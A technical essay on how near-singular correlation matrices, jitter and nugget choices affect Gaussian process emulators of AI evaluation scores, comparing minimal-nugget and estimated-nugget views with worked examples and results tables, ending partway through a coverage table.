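Rounding error is the harm that the condition number measures directly. *Numerically Stable Sparse Gaussian Processes via Minimum Separation using Cover Trees* (Terenin, Burt and colleagues, 2024) quotes a guarantee that the Cholesky decomposition will succeed if the condition number is low enough for the size of the matrix. For 54 configurations, the guarantee holds up to a condition number of about 6 × 10¹² in double precision but only about 10,000 in single precision. The guarantee is cautious, and many matrices with higher condition numbers cause no trouble. A negative predicted variance is an obvious symptom of serious rounding error, according to *Xsec* (2020), which describes software that predicts particle-physics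 cross-sections.

With only two configurations, rounding makes the emulator's calculation fail when the computer stores their correlation as exactly 1. If the correlation is exp(−d²), where d is the distance between the configurations, this happens when d is below about 0.00017 in single precision or 0.000000007 in double precision. In practice, two configurations that close together are usually the same configuration run twice.

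Nearly coincident configurations also disrupt the search for a length-scale, because the software cannot compute the likelihood at any value where the Cholesky decomposition fails. Scott (2026), in *The Danger of Double Precision*, measured the consequences on a standard two-input test function with 30 noise-free points, 20 spread out and ten clustered. The condition number at the best-fitting settings was about 10²¹, far beyond what double precision can handle, so the search settled on a length-scale of 0.55 for the second input instead of 1.78. The data were about 600,000 times less probable under the double-precision fit than under the best one. Near the cluster, the stated standard deviation was on average 8.4 times as large as under the best fit.

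Some of this loss comes from how software handles failures. According to Scott, the widely used library scikit-learn returns a gradient of zero when the decomposition fails, so the optimiser stops there as if it had found the best value. An optimiser that rejected the failed point and tried a shorter step did better at every precision he tested.

Scott also used the emulator to choose its own test points, with the average-reduction rule that ACE uses. On a quadratic function, the double-precision run ended with an error 214 times that of the high-precision run. But both errors were less than a millionth of the function's variation, so an evaluation score based on a hundred problems could not show the difference. Scott's points had almost no noise. When he added some, the condition number and the precision needed both fell.

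The third harm is the false slope in the two-prompt example, which can occur without rounding error or a failed decomposition. The emulator fits a meaningless difference exactly and extrapolates it to untested configurations. Computing with more digits would not correct the resulting prediction of 8.5.

Jitter often fails to help for the same reason. *GpFlash* (Marchildon, 2026) lists the default nuggets of several Gaussian process libraries. In the two-prompt example, scikit-learn's 10⁻¹⁰ leaves the prediction at 8.5, and GPflow's 10⁻⁶ lowers it only to 4.6. According to *GpFlash*, GPy and GPyTorch start with no nugget and add one only if the decomposition fails, which it doesn't here. Any rule that adds only as much nugget as the arithmetic needs would also add none. *Why not to use the Gaussian kernel* (Karvonen and Oates, 2026) reports defaults of 10⁻⁸ for GPy and 10⁻⁶ for GPyTorch, but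 the predictions would still be 8.4 and 4.6.

### When the two scores are equal

If both prompts score 0.72, the gap is zero, and dividing zero by 1 − ρ gives zero. The prediction at distance 0.5 is then 0.718, the same as from one test. The condition number is still 2 million, because it depends only on where the configurations are, not on their scores. A high condition number therefore means that any gap in the scores will be magnified, but not that a gap exists.

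The emulator's predictive uncertainty can be too small even when the two tests have equal scores. With one test, the predictive standard deviation at distance 0.5 is 0.63 times the process standard deviation. Adding a second test only 0.001 from the first cuts this to 0.30, because the formula treats the pair as an exact measurement of the slope, here zero. With a nugget of 0.05, it rises back to 0.64.

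The length-scale estimate can also go wrong. For two scores and a known mean, the quantity that maximum likelihood minimises reduces to a simple expression, apart from a constant:

equal scores that differ from the mean: log[(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)]

scores equally far above and below the mean: log[(1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ)]

The first expression keeps falling as ρ approaches 1, so the best length-scale is infinite. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* (2022) proves this for any number of noise-free observations that all differ from the assumed mean by the same amount. The fitted Gaussian process is then degenerate. An AI model that passes every test could produce such data if the tester had assumed a lower mean. The paper recommends that software check for this case and warn the user.

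The second expression is lowest when ρ is zero. Fitting the length-scale to the scores of 0.70 and 0.72 alone would therefore make it so short that the emulator treats the two prompts as unrelated. This removes the prediction of 8.5, but the emulator then predicts the mean almost everywhere. In a larger data set, the other scores also influence the length-scale, so a noisy pair would shorten it but not necessarily make it useless.

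### Four neighbouring cells of the AgentCE-Bench grid

Configurations don't have to be 0.001 apart for a false slope to appear. Take the four cells of the AgentCE-Bench grid with 5 or 7 hidden slots and 19 or 21 decoys. With both axes scaled to run from 0 to 1, neighbours are 0.1 apart in hidden slots and 0.08 apart in decoys. Under exp(−d²), the correlation between two cells is the product of one correlation for each axis, 0.990 for hidden slots and 0.994 for decoys. The eigenvalues of R are also products, and so is the condition number:

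(1.990 / 0.00995) × (1.994 / 0.00638) ≈ 200 × 312.5 = 62,500

The smallest eigenvalue, 0.00006, belongs to the pattern in which opposite corners of the square move together. This pattern measures whether two extra decoys hurt more with 7 hidden slots than with 5. To estimate it, the emulator must compare two small differences, each of which may be mostly noise.

Yang and colleagues have six puzzles for each cell, so one more pass raises a cell's score by 17 points. Suppose a tester has run only these four cells and wants to predict the score for the cell with 15 hidden slots and 10 decoys. Without a nugget, the tested cell with 7 hidden slots and 19 decoys has a weight of about 19 in the prediction, so one extra pass there would raise the predicted score by about 320 points. With a nugget of 0.05, the condition number drops to about 80 and the weight to about 1, so the same extra pass raises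 the prediction by 17 points.

With scores this coarse and no nugget, the predictions are already useless at a condition number of 62,500, even though that value is numerically harmless in single precision.

### Why spacing alone does not prevent the problem

No two cells in the full AgentCE-Bench grid are closer than 0.08. Under the kernel exp(−d²), the correlation matrix for two cells at that distance has a condition number of only 312.5, but the matrix for all 54 cells has a condition number of about 2 × 10¹⁹, several thousand times the double-precision limit. Adding a nugget of 0.05 to the diagonal keeps it below 1,100.

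Karvonen and Oates prove a result that explains this. For correlation functions that depend only on the separation between points, the condition number is at least

1 / (share of one score's variance that remains once all the other scores are known)

The covariance matrix becomes nearly singular when the score at one test configuration is almost determined by the scores at the others. One very close neighbour can be enough, and so can a dozen moderately close ones, just as a smooth curve through several points leaves little doubt about a point between them.

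Adding points to a fixed region makes each score easier to predict from the rest. Terenin and colleagues prove that the noise-free condition number grows without limit as a tester adds random points to a bounded region. It stays bounded if the points keep a minimum distance from each other, but then the region has to grow to fit more points. Harshvardhan and Ranjan add that near-singularity is less likely with more input variables, since the same number of points is spread more thinly. By this reasoning, reducing ACE's 512 coordinates to two makes crowding more likely.

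Increasing the length-scale has the same effect as squeezing all the points together. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) shows that as the length-scale grows, most eigenvalues shrink to zero at different speeds, so they end up orders of magnitude apart. With the Gaussian function, the slowest of these to shrink corresponds to a straight-line trend in the scores, and the faster ones correspond to finer patterns. A pair of points has only the straight-line trend, so doubling a long length-scale multiplies its condition number by four. For 30 scattered points with two inputs, the theory that Scott uses gives a factor of about 16,000 per doubling. For the AgentCE-Bench grid, whose finest pattern is of degree 5 in hidden slots and 8 in decoys, it gives about 67 million.

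The length-scale search is therefore risky even on a well-spaced grid. The risk is greater when a model's scores fall steadily along both axes, because long length-scales then have a higher likelihood.

### Why smoother correlation functions suffer more

The smoother the function is assumed to be, the more closely a few scores determine the rest. Karvonen and Oates show that this effect is extreme with the Gaussian covariance function. With only eight equally spaced points on an interval half as long as the length-scale, the condition number of the covariance matrix passed 10¹⁶. It remained far lower with Matérn covariance functions.

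Scott found the same order when he fitted the length-scales to data. The table gives typical condition numbers for 30 points at the best fit, converted from his figures in bits.

| Correlation function | All points spread out | A third of the points clustered |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 4 × 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10²⁰ |
| Matérn 5/2 | 1 × 10⁸ | 4 × 10¹⁵ |
| Matérn 3/2 | 9 × 10⁵ | 1 × 10¹⁰ |

In double precision, only the Gaussian function with a cluster is clearly over the limit, and Matérn 5/2 is right at it. In single precision, where the limit is about 8 million, only the spread-out design with Matérn 3/2 is safe.

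The Gaussian function does so badly because using it means assuming that the scores follow an analytic function, which is completely determined by its values in any small region. As Karvonen and Oates put it, local information becomes global information. In the two-prompt example, two noise-free tests very close together reduce the standard deviation at distance 0.5 to 0.30 of the process standard deviation. A third test beside them adds information about the curvature and lowers it to 0.12, and a fourth lowers it to 0.04. An emulator with four nearly identical prompts would thus report almost no uncertainty about the score halfway across the axis.

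Karvonen and Oates recommend a Matérn function with ν of 3/2 or 5/2 as the default, and object to adding a nugget merely to make the Gaussian function computable. This is good advice for avoiding rounding errors and failed decompositions, but it doesn't remove false slopes. With the same two scores and length-scale, Matérn 5/2 predicts 6.0 at distance 0.5 and Matérn 3/2 predicts 3.7, because both assume that the emulated function has a slope and that two close points measure it. The exponential function exp(−d/ℓ), the Matérn with ν = 1/2, doesn't assume this. Its prediction, 0.715, depends only on the nearer score, but its curves are too jagged to extend a real smooth trend beyond the tested points.

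## The view that the nugget should be as small as the arithmetic allows

A nugget of 0.05 removes the false slope between two nearly identical prompts, but it would flatten a real slope just as much. Whether it is worse to keep a false slope or lose a real one depends on whether the scores are exact. Ranjan and colleagues, who wrote for engineers with deterministic simulators, argue that the nugget should be only as large as necessary for a computer to invert the matrix, and zero if the matrix can be inverted without one.

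### Why smoothing an exact output loses information

Their main example is a simulator of the tides in the Bay of Fundy, in eastern Canada. Given a location for a turbine, it returns the average power the turbine could extract. A run takes about an hour on four processors, and repeating it gives the same answer to within machine precision. A more realistic version, with a finer grid and ten layers of water, would need 5,120 times as much computation.

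The engineers already know the simulator's output at a tested location, but an emulator with a nugget predicts a slightly different value there and adds uncertainty. This is worst at peaks, because smoothing pulls a high output down towards its neighbours, and the engineers wanted to find the peak. Building and installing the first turbine would cost roughly $20 million, so they needed to know the best location and how much power to expect there. Unlike an interpolating emulator, a smoothing one can predict a maximum below the best run already made.

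On this view, closely spaced runs are valuable. A search for a maximum keeps adding runs near the best ones so far, so runs cluster around the peak. If the output is exact and smooth, the small differences between those runs measure the slope and curvature there, but an emulator with a large nugget treats those differences as noise.

Ranjan and colleagues also object to the usual alternative, estimating the nugget by maximum likelihood. Software can't compute the likelihood when the nugget is too small for the matrix to be inverted, so programmers guess a minimum. The estimate often ends up close to that minimum, and the guess then determines how much the emulator smooths.

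### Deriving the lower bound

The replacement for the guess is a formula. Let λ₁ and λₙ be the smallest and largest eigenvalues of R, and κ = λₙ/λ₁ its condition number. A nugget raises every eigenvalue by δ, so the condition number stays within a threshold eᵃ if

(λₙ + δ) / (λ₁ + δ) ≤ eᵃ

Multiplying out and collecting the terms in δ gives δ(eᵃ − 1) ≥ λₙ − eᵃλ₁. Since λ₁ = λₙ/κ, this is the same as

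δ ≥ λₙ(κ − eᵃ) / [κ(eᵃ − 1)]

If κ is already below eᵃ, the right-hand side is negative and the matrix is sufficiently well-conditioned without a nugget. The rule therefore sets the nugget to the right-hand side or zero, whichever is larger.

To choose the threshold, Ranjan and colleagues simulated 5,000 correlation matrices for each of several combinations of sample size and number of inputs. They placed the points with maximin Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads them evenly over each input and keeps the closest pair as far apart as possible. They drew each θ in the Gaussian function exp(−θd²) from an exponential distribution with mean 1, which favours long length-scales. For each combination, they recorded how often the Cholesky decomposition failed and the average natural logarithm of the condition number. They compared the two and chose a = 25, a threshold of about 72 billion.

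This is a cautious choice. The double-precision limit that Harshvardhan and Ranjan use is about 60,000 times higher than e²⁵. For 54 configurations, the guarantee quoted by Terenin and colleagues holds up to a condition number of 6 × 10¹², which is also well above e²⁵. The average probably understates the condition number at which a decomposition fails, because it includes many well-behaved matrices.

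The resulting nuggets are tiny. No eigenvalue can exceed the number of configurations, n, so the bound can't exceed n/(e²⁵ − 1), or about 1.4 × 10⁻¹¹ times n. For the full AgentCE-Bench grid with the function exp(−d²), the correlation matrix has a condition number of about 2 × 10¹⁹, and the bound is roughly 5 × 10⁻¹⁰. If the process standard deviation is 25 percentage points, that nugget represents noise with a standard deviation of about 0.0006 points.

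The software recalculates the bound for every length-scale it tries, so short length-scales get no nugget and long length-scales get a small one. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression is Ill-Posed* recommends either this kind of adjustment or a cap on the length-scale.

Harshvardhan and Ranjan compare the nugget with dropping the smallest singular values from the inverse. They found that the second method's results are more sensitive to the cutoff than the nugget's are to δ. They also suggest adding δ to every entry of R instead of only to the diagonal, which would preserve interpolation. For two configurations, however, this leaves the small eigenvalue at 1 − ρ and raises the large one, so the condition number gets worse.

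### Correcting for the nugget by iteration

Even the smallest workable nugget leaves a gap between the fitted surface and the data. Ranjan and colleagues reduce it with iterative regularization, an established technique for nearly singular equations. Let w be the list of the outputs' deviations from the mean. An interpolator needs t = R⁻¹w, which the computer can't calculate accurately. The procedure approaches it in rounds:

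1. Solve (R + δI)t₁ = w. This is the ordinary fit with a nugget.
2. Calculate the errors that remain at the tested points, w − Rt₁.
3. Solve the same equations with those errors in place of w, and add the solution to t₁.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the errors are small enough.

The software decomposes the matrix only once, so extra rounds are cheap. After M rounds, the solution is

t_M = Σ δᵏ⁻¹ (R + δI)⁻ᵏ w, summed over k from 1 to M

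Ranjan and colleagues prove that the prediction and its variance converge to those of the interpolator for any nugget between 0 and 1 that makes the matrix well-conditioned.

The eigenvalues determine how fast this happens. Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, M rounds with nugget δ recover a share 1 − [δ/(λ + δ)]ᴹ of the exact solution. If λ equals the nugget, one round recovers half and five rounds recover 97%. If λ is a hundredth of the nugget, 20 rounds recover only 18%. A larger starting nugget therefore needs more rounds, which is why Ranjan and colleagues start from the lower bound.

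They recommend iterating only when making predictions. The length-scale search also needs a determinant, which becomes less stable to compute with more rounds, so the search uses only the first round.

### Results on test functions

The GoldPrice function is a standard test formula with two inputs. With 70 spread-out runs, the estimated nugget was 1.06 × 10⁻⁵, almost exactly the imposed minimum of 10⁻⁵, and the fitted surface was visibly wrong in the middle of the input space. Setting the nugget to the lower bound of 5.26 × 10⁻¹⁰, about 20,000 times smaller, gave a much closer fit. The length-scales also grew by about half or more, so the model with the larger nugget had been wigglier.

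Ranjan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on 50 random designs of each size. The table gives the median error at new points as the base-10 logarithm of a squared error, so a difference of 1 means a factor of ten. The borehole model has eight inputs and calculates the flow of water through a borehole between two aquifers.

| Function and number of runs | Estimated nugget, minimum 10⁻⁵ | Estimated nugget, minimum 10⁻¹⁰ | Lower bound | Lower bound, 20 rounds |
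|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoldPrice, 25 | 4.59 | 4.49 | 4.28 | – |
| GoldPrice, 50 | 3.45 | 3.40 | 3.22 | – |
| GoldPrice, 75 | 3.34 | 2.76 | 2.29 | 2.08 |
| GoldPrice, 100 | 3.23 | 2.30 | 1.94 | 1.69 |
| Borehole, 50 | 4.01 | 3.90 | 3.73 | – |
| Borehole, 75 | 4.04 | 3.81 | 3.57 | – |
| Borehole, 100 | 4.13 | 3.74 | 3.37 | – |
| Borehole, 125 | 4.23 | 3.77 | 3.64 | – |

The lower bound had the smallest median error every time. For GoldPrice with 100 runs, the squared error was about 20 times smaller than with a minimum of 10⁻⁵, but only 2.3 times smaller than with a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰. Most of the improvement came from replacing a badly chosen minimum, which a programmer could have done without the formula. On a third function, Perm, which has three inputs, lowering the minimum hardly helped. With 100 runs, the error was 4.02 with a minimum of 10⁻⁵, 3.90 with a minimum of 10⁻¹⁰, and 2.60 with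 the lower bound.

The dashes mark cases where the matrices were generally well conditioned and the bound was zero, so there was nothing to iterate. The borehole results therefore compare an estimated nugget with no nugget. They support interpolating exact data, but don't test the repair of a near-singular matrix.

The error measure also complicates the comparison, because it is a Mahalanobis distance, which scales the errors by the covariance that each fitted model implies. A model with a larger estimated variance scores better for the same errors, so the table partly compares the models' estimates of their own uncertainty. In the borehole results with a minimum of 10⁻⁵, the measured error rises steadily from 50 runs to 125, although more runs should improve the predictions.

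### The tidal power simulator

Ranjan and colleagues had 533 runs of the tidal simulator on a grid of locations. They fitted the emulators to 100 of those runs and predicted the other 433.

| | Estimated nugget | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Nugget | 0.046 | about 0 |
| Error at the 100 fitted points (log scale) | 6.63 | −26.58 |
| Error at the other 433 points (log scale) | about 10 | about 10 |
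| Highest predicted power (watts) | 1.4 × 10⁸ | 1.6 × 10⁸ |

The fit at the tested points went from poor to essentially exact, but predictions elsewhere hardly changed. The predicted maximum rose by about 14% and stayed at almost the same location. Ranjan and colleagues consider the higher figure more accurate, though they don't compare it with the largest output among the 533 runs.

Maximum likelihood can fit the simulator's output as smooth variation plus noise or as rough variation without noise, and here the two fits predicted new locations about equally well. The estimated nugget implies random error about a fifth as large as the typical variation in power, although the simulator has none. The emulator without a nugget has length-scales less than half as long. A near-singular matrix doesn't explain this difference, because the bound was zero and the computer could invert the matrix without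 a nugget. An arbitrary minimum doesn't explain it either, because the estimated nugget was thousands of times larger than its minimum of 10⁻⁵.

A likely reason is that the model doesn't suit the simulator. Harshvardhan and Ranjan say that a standard Gaussian process is inadequate for a related simulator of the same tidal passage, whose output surface changes abruptly in roughness from place to place. The case for the smallest nugget assumes that the output is exact and that the engineer is confident in the correlation function. Ranjan and colleagues state both conditions and accept that "a little smoothing might be a good idea" if either fails.

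### Lowering the power from 2 to 1.99

The Gaussian correlation function is the p = 2 case of the family exp(−θdᵖ), where 0 < p ≤ 2. Ranjan and colleagues found that lowering p from 2 to 1.99 made near-singular matrices much rarer in spread-out designs. They suspect that the Gaussian is a special limiting case. This fits Karvonen and Oates's explanation that the Gaussian's poor conditioning comes from the infinite smoothness of the process, which occurs only at p = 2.

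Lowering the power p below 2 helps little when points are very close together. Ranjan and colleagues found that the correlation matrix was still often nearly singular when a search had concentrated its runs in one region. They also report that lower powers can give larger errors and sometimes worse fits. In the two-prompt example, the prediction of 8.5 falls only to 8.0 with a power of 1.99, and to 6.2 with 1.95.

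Changing the covariance function can sometimes remove the need for jitter. Buathong, Ginsbourger and Krityakierne (2020), in *Kernels over Sets of Finite Sets using RKHS Embeddings*, modelled functions whose inputs are sets, such as a choice of monitoring wells from 25 candidates. One common covariance averages the correlations between the members of two sets. With 25 wells, its matrix has rank at most 25, so it is singular when more than 25 sets are tested. Applying a Gaussian function to the distance between sets makes the matrix invertible in exact arithmetic if the sets are all different. The number of earlier models limits the rank of ProEval's score features in the same way, but this solution would often fail there because many questions have identical features.

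### Later work on exact simulators

A tiny nugget does not guarantee a close fit to the data. Andrianakis and Challenor (2012), in *The effect of the nugget on Gaussian process emulators of computer models*, distinguish two kinds of peak in the likelihood. At one, the error at the tested points shrinks towards zero with the nugget, while at the other it stays constant whatever the nugget and can be as large as that of an ordinary least-squares regression. A possible explanation is that, if the length-scale is long enough, most eigenvalues are smaller than even a tiny nugget, which then suppresses the patterns that belong to them. Andrianakis and Challenor propose a penalty in the likelihood that limits how much of the output the emulator may leave unexplained, and illustrate it on a climate model.

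Other researchers want a larger nugget even when the simulator is exact. Pepelyshev (2010), in *The role of the nugget term in the Gaussian process method*, recommends one even for deterministic models with no internal numerical error, because it makes the estimated correlation parameter more reliable.

Gattiglio, Grigoryeva and Tamborrino (2024), in *Nearest Neighbors GParareal*, had both exact outputs and tight clusters. Their algorithm solves differential equations by repeatedly refining a set of starting values, and successive versions of the same value lie very close together. They considered a lower bound of the kind Ranjan and colleagues recommend, but chose the nugget by maximum likelihood from a grid of candidates. The original version of the algorithm had no automatic way to set the nugget, and they warn that a fixed value can be too conservative and hurt performance.

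The nugget's exact value may also matter little once it is small. *Computer emulation with non-stationary Gaussian processes* (2013) typically used a nugget of 10⁻⁷ and found no significant effect on its own emulator's estimates.

### Default settings in software

Most default nuggets in common software roughly follow the smallest-nugget view, whether or not the programmers intended it. The last column of the table converts each nugget into the noise it would represent if the process standard deviation were 25 percentage points. For libraries that add jitter to the covariance matrix, the conversion assumes the user has first rescaled the scores so that the process variance is about 1.

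| Software | Default nugget or jitter | Equivalent noise (points) |
|---|---|---|
| DACE (Matlab) | none | 0 |
| Dakota | none | 0 |
| GPfit (R) | the lower bound | at most 0.0007 for 54 configurations |
| scikit-learn | 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.00025 |
| GPy | 10⁻⁸, or none unless the decomposition fails | at most about 0.0025 |
| GPflow | 10⁻⁶ | 0.025 |
| GPyTorch | 10⁻⁶, or none unless the decomposition fails | at most about 0.025 |

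GPy and GPyTorch have alternative entries because Karvonen and Oates's account differs from Marchildon's. The entries for DACE and GPfit come from Erickson, Ankenman and Sanchez (2017), who compared eight packages in *Comparison of Gaussian process modeling software*. GPfit never estimates the nugget, and they consider it best suited to noiseless data. Its default power is 1.95. It was orders of magnitude slower than the others and became impractical beyond about 100 points, which would rule it out for a benchmark of 1,300 questions.

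The manual page for the *nugget* setting in Dakota, an engineering toolkit from Sandia National Laboratories, describes two automatic options. The first assumes the worst possible condition number and calculates the nugget needed to correct it. The second measures the condition number first, so that it adds no nugget to a well-conditioned matrix.

*GP+* (Yousefpour, Zanjani Foumani and colleagues, 2023) describes how the R package GPM chooses the nugget by predictive accuracy. GPM first requires the smallest eigenvalue to be at least some fairly large value, such as 0.01, which makes the likelihood easier to optimise. It then relaxes the requirement in steps, starting each search from the previous solution. Finally, it picks the step whose model best predicts each observation from the others. If smoothing improves those predictions, GPM can keep a much larger nugget than the arithmetic requires.

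### Applying the rule to evaluation scores

None of these papers discusses AI evaluations, but their formulas apply to the earlier examples. For the two prompts that scored 0.70 and 0.72, the condition number is 2 million, far below the threshold of 72 billion, so the lower bound on the nugget is zero and the prediction remains 850%. The prompts would have to be about 0.000005 apart before the rule added any nugget, and by then the prediction would be about 148,000%. The bound is also zero for the four neighbouring AgentCE-Bench cells, where one extra pass can move a prediction by 320 points.

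Iteration would undo a partial repair. GPflow's jitter of 10⁻⁶ lowers the two-prompt prediction from 8.5 to 4.6, and five rounds of correction would bring it back to 8.3, because the method is designed to converge to the interpolator, which predicts 8.5 here.

The threshold of 72 billion is also far too high for AI software that runs in single precision. But even with the single-precision limit of 8.4 million, the rule would add no nugget for the two prompts or the four cells. The rule keeps the matrix inversion numerically stable, but it assumes the scores are exact.

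Some evaluations nearly meet that assumption. One is a language model's average loss on a fixed text, which measures how well the model predicts each word. Another is a multiple-choice test scored using the probabilities the model gives to each answer, rather than only whether its choice is right or wrong. With the same software and hardware, both can give nearly identical results every time, and the results should change gradually if the tester varies a continuous setting, such as the proportions in which two models' weights are blended. The assumption also requires that the tester care about that particular text or set of questions, rather than treat it as a sample from a wider subject.

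A repeatable score does not by itself justify a minimal nugget. An agent that always chooses its most probable next word may pass or fail the same puzzle every time, yet a slightly reworded prompt could reverse the result. Interpolation would then reproduce the score exactly but extrapolate a meaningless slope from it.

For noisy simulators, Harshvardhan and Ranjan themselves recommend estimating the nugget along with the other parameters, using the lower bound only as the minimum for that search. They would skip the iteration because "interpolation is not the objective". They also acknowledge the argument that no realistic computer model is truly deterministic, in which case some smoothing is always desirable.

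With noisy scores, the lower bound on the nugget would rarely matter. *Controlling Sources of Inaccuracy in Stochastic Kriging* (2017) concludes that numerical error is under control if either the points are well separated or the noise is not too small. On the AgentCE-Bench grid, a nugget of 0.05 is about 100 million times the lower bound.

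## The view that the nugget should be estimated from the data

Ranjan and colleagues allow some smoothing if the output is not exact or the correlation function is in doubt. Gramacy and Lee (2012) argue in *Cases for the nugget in modeling computer experiments* that at least one of these conditions nearly always holds. They recommend estimating the nugget along with the other parameters, even for a simulator that gives the same output every time. They agree that a nugget makes the matrix easier to invert, but call this benefit "a bit of a red herring" compared with the errors in a typical emulator's assumptions.

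### Four errors that smoothing can absorb

No simulator matches reality exactly. If engineers have real measurements, they can model the simulator's bias with another Gaussian process, but the measurements contain noise, and modelling that noise is equivalent to adding a nugget. Without measurements, they can't estimate the bias and usually ignore it. Gramacy and Lee see no benefit in exactly reproducing an output known to be wrong. This is the weakest of their four arguments, because a nugget represents errors that are independent at each point. If a simulator's output is 10% too high everywhere, a smoothed emulator's predictions will be too.

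The standard emulator also assumes stationarity, meaning that the function varies by similar amounts and over similar distances everywhere. Many functions are flat in one region and steep in another, and engineers rarely have enough runs to fit a model that allows for this. The correlation function is also a guess, and engineers often choose the Gaussian because it is convenient.

The last error is treating an output as exact because it is repeatable. Gramacy and Lee give the example of a short program that uses its input x to seed a random-number generator, then returns a smooth function g(x) plus a random number. The program is deterministic, since the same x always gives the same output. But two almost identical inputs get unrelated random numbers, and an interpolating emulator would reproduce those numbers instead of g. In a variant, the program returns g(x) for 90% of seeds and a different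 function for the rest, like a solver that occasionally settles on a wrong solution. Running either program twice at the same input would not reveal the problem.

### Stein's warning about smooth functions

Gramacy and Lee also cite Michael Stein, the statistician who prefers Matérn functions to the Gaussian. Stein proved that the smoother the process, the smaller an error must be to have a negligible effect, and he therefore strongly cautions against leaving out the nugget.

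This is because an error matters if its variance, as a share of the process variance, is comparable to the smallest eigenvalue of R, and that eigenvalue is smaller for smoother correlation functions. Scott's typical condition numbers for 30 spread-out points imply a smallest eigenvalue of at most about 7 × 10⁻¹⁰ with the Gaussian function and 3 × 10⁻⁵ with Matérn 3/2. If the process standard deviation is 25 percentage points, noise with a standard deviation of 0.0007 points is enough to obscure the finest pattern under the Gaussian function, compared with 0.14 points under Matérn 3/2.

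In a simulation by Pepelyshev, tiny errors in the outputs greatly shortened the estimated length-scale when the model had no nugget. He generated 1,000 sets of eight equally spaced outputs from a process with correlation exp(−d²/ψ) and a true ψ of 1.5, then estimated ψ by maximum likelihood. Without a nugget, the average estimate was 1.44 for exact outputs but only 0.14 after he added noise of at most 1% of the process standard deviation. Because the length-scale is proportional to √ψ, this cut it to about a third. With a nugget of 0.01 (in a slightly different parametrisation), the averages were 0.54 for exact outputs and 0.58 for noisy ones. The nugget made the estimate stable but left it far below the true value.

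Some engineers would continue to interpolate but use a rougher correlation function, such as a Matérn. Gramacy and Lee reply that the Matérn's smoothness is hard to estimate, and that most users do not want a better interpolation of a program's quirks. In their experience, the equations behind a simulator have smooth solutions and the roughness comes from the code.

### How a likelihood can have two peaks

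Closely spaced configurations can help to estimate the nugget, because they show how much scores differ when the inputs hardly do. In an invented example, a tester runs four pairs of nearly identical prompts, with each pair far from the others. The scores are 39 and 41, 67 and 73, 43 and 47, and 81 and 89, and the mean is 60. Let A be the average squared distance of the pair averages from the mean, here 337.5, and B the average squared half-gap within pairs, here 7.5. If the correlation within each pair is practically 1, the maximum likelihood estimates are

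noise variance = 2B = 15

process variance = A − B = 330

nugget = 15 / 330 ≈ 0.045

The noise therefore has a standard deviation of about 3.9 points.

A model with no nugget, a process variance of 345 and a correlation of 0.957 within each pair gives the same eight scores exactly the same likelihood. In that model, the gaps within pairs are real differences between the prompts. If the prompts in each pair are 0.001 apart, the length-scale under the Gaussian function would be only about 0.003, so the emulator would predict the mean almost everywhere else. The tester can distinguish the two explanations by using pairs with different spacings, because real differences shrink with the spacing and noise doesn't. Repeating a run at the same configuration also works if the noise changes from run to run. Gramacy's chapter *Heteroskedasticity* calls such replication a "tried and true" way of separating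 signal from noise.

With more data, the two explanations often appear as separate peaks in the likelihood, one with a short length-scale and little noise, the other with a long length-scale and a lot of noise. A search that starts near one peak may never find the other. Pepelyshev found two peaks even for seven exact points from a sine wave once he added a fixed nugget. He regards the peak at the longer length-scale as false, but warns that it may be the higher one for some data.

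An emulator can fit badly if its parameters are set at the wrong peak of the likelihood. *Predicting the Output From a Stochastic Computer Model When a Deterministic Approximation* (2019) describes a fit that was almost a straight line, with steep jumps towards the observed points. The authors attribute this to the nugget of 10⁻⁴ they had added to make the matrix invertible. A smaller nugget would have prevented the bad fit but caused numerical errors. The emulator's excess variance also accounted for most of the real noise in a second, stochastic simulator, so the authors underestimated that noise.

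Better searches solve part of the problem. Gramacy and Lee average over many plausible parameter values instead of choosing one, using a sampling method designed to handle two peaks. In *Multi-fidelity Gaussian process regression for noisy outputs and non-nested experimental designs*, Baillie, Kerleguer and colleagues (2025) start the search from several places because the result can depend heavily on the starting point. In *Noise Estimation in Gaussian Process Regression*, Ameli and Shadden (2022) show that for any given length-scale, estimating the noise and process variances reduces to solving an equation with one unknown, their ratio. Their method was much faster than a conventional search and insensitive to the starting guess. But the tester still has to choose between length-scales, and a better search can't help if the false peak is the higher one.

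### Prediction error with sparse data

Gramacy and Lee first tested a wavy function of one input, sin(10πx)/2x + (x − 1)⁴. They drew 20 random points, fitted one emulator with an estimated nugget and one with no nugget, and repeated this 10,000 times. The table gives the mean squared errors.

| Mean squared error | Estimated nugget | No nugget |
|---|---|---|
| Best design | 0.025 | 0.006 |
| Lower quartile | 0.100 | 0.085 |
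| Median | 0.126 | 0.140 |
| Average | 0.185 | 0.193 |
| Upper quartile | 0.191 | 0.229 |
| Worst design | 1.299 | 1.351 |

The nugget lowered the average error by only 4%, though with 10,000 repeats this difference is statistically beyond doubt. Interpolation did better in the most favourable designs, probably because the points happened to fall where the function varied most. In less favourable designs, the interpolating emulator could predict values far outside the range of the data. Gramacy and Lee concede that with one input, evenly spaced points would remove much of the problem, but an even grid becomes impractical with many inputs.

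### Coverage

The stronger evidence concerns coverage, the share of true values inside the emulator's stated intervals. Gramacy and Lee used 90% intervals on four test functions, with 100 random designs for each:

- A sine wave with a narrow dip near its top violates the assumption of stationarity. The dip is about 0.13 deep, on a wave of height 1.
- An exponential function of two inputs, x₁ exp(−x₁² − x₂²), violates it less obviously.
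- The Friedman function has five inputs that affect the output at different rates. The emulator wrongly used one length-scale for all of them.
- An optimisation program searches for the lowest point of a surface with about a dozen local minima. A small change in the starting point can send it to a different minimum, so its output jumps although the true minimum varies smoothly.

They then used a NASA simulator of a rocket booster, the Langley Glide-Back Booster, re-entering the atmosphere. The simulator calculates the forces on the booster from its speed, angle of attack and sideslip angle. Behaviour changes abruptly at the speed of sound. Some runs settle on a wrong solution that an automatic checker misses, and two runs with very close inputs can produce one right solution and one wrong one. Gramacy and Lee had 3,041 runs for one output, the roll force. They repeatedly fitted the emulators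 to about a twentieth of the runs and predicted the rest.

| Test | Runs used | Average coverage, estimated nugget | Average coverage, no nugget | Lowest coverage, estimated nugget | Lowest coverage, no nugget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sine wave with dip | 10 | 85% | 65% | 32% | 6.5% |
| Exponential | 20 | 90% | 87% | 55% | 40% |
| Friedman | 25 | 92% | 88% | 55% | 46% |
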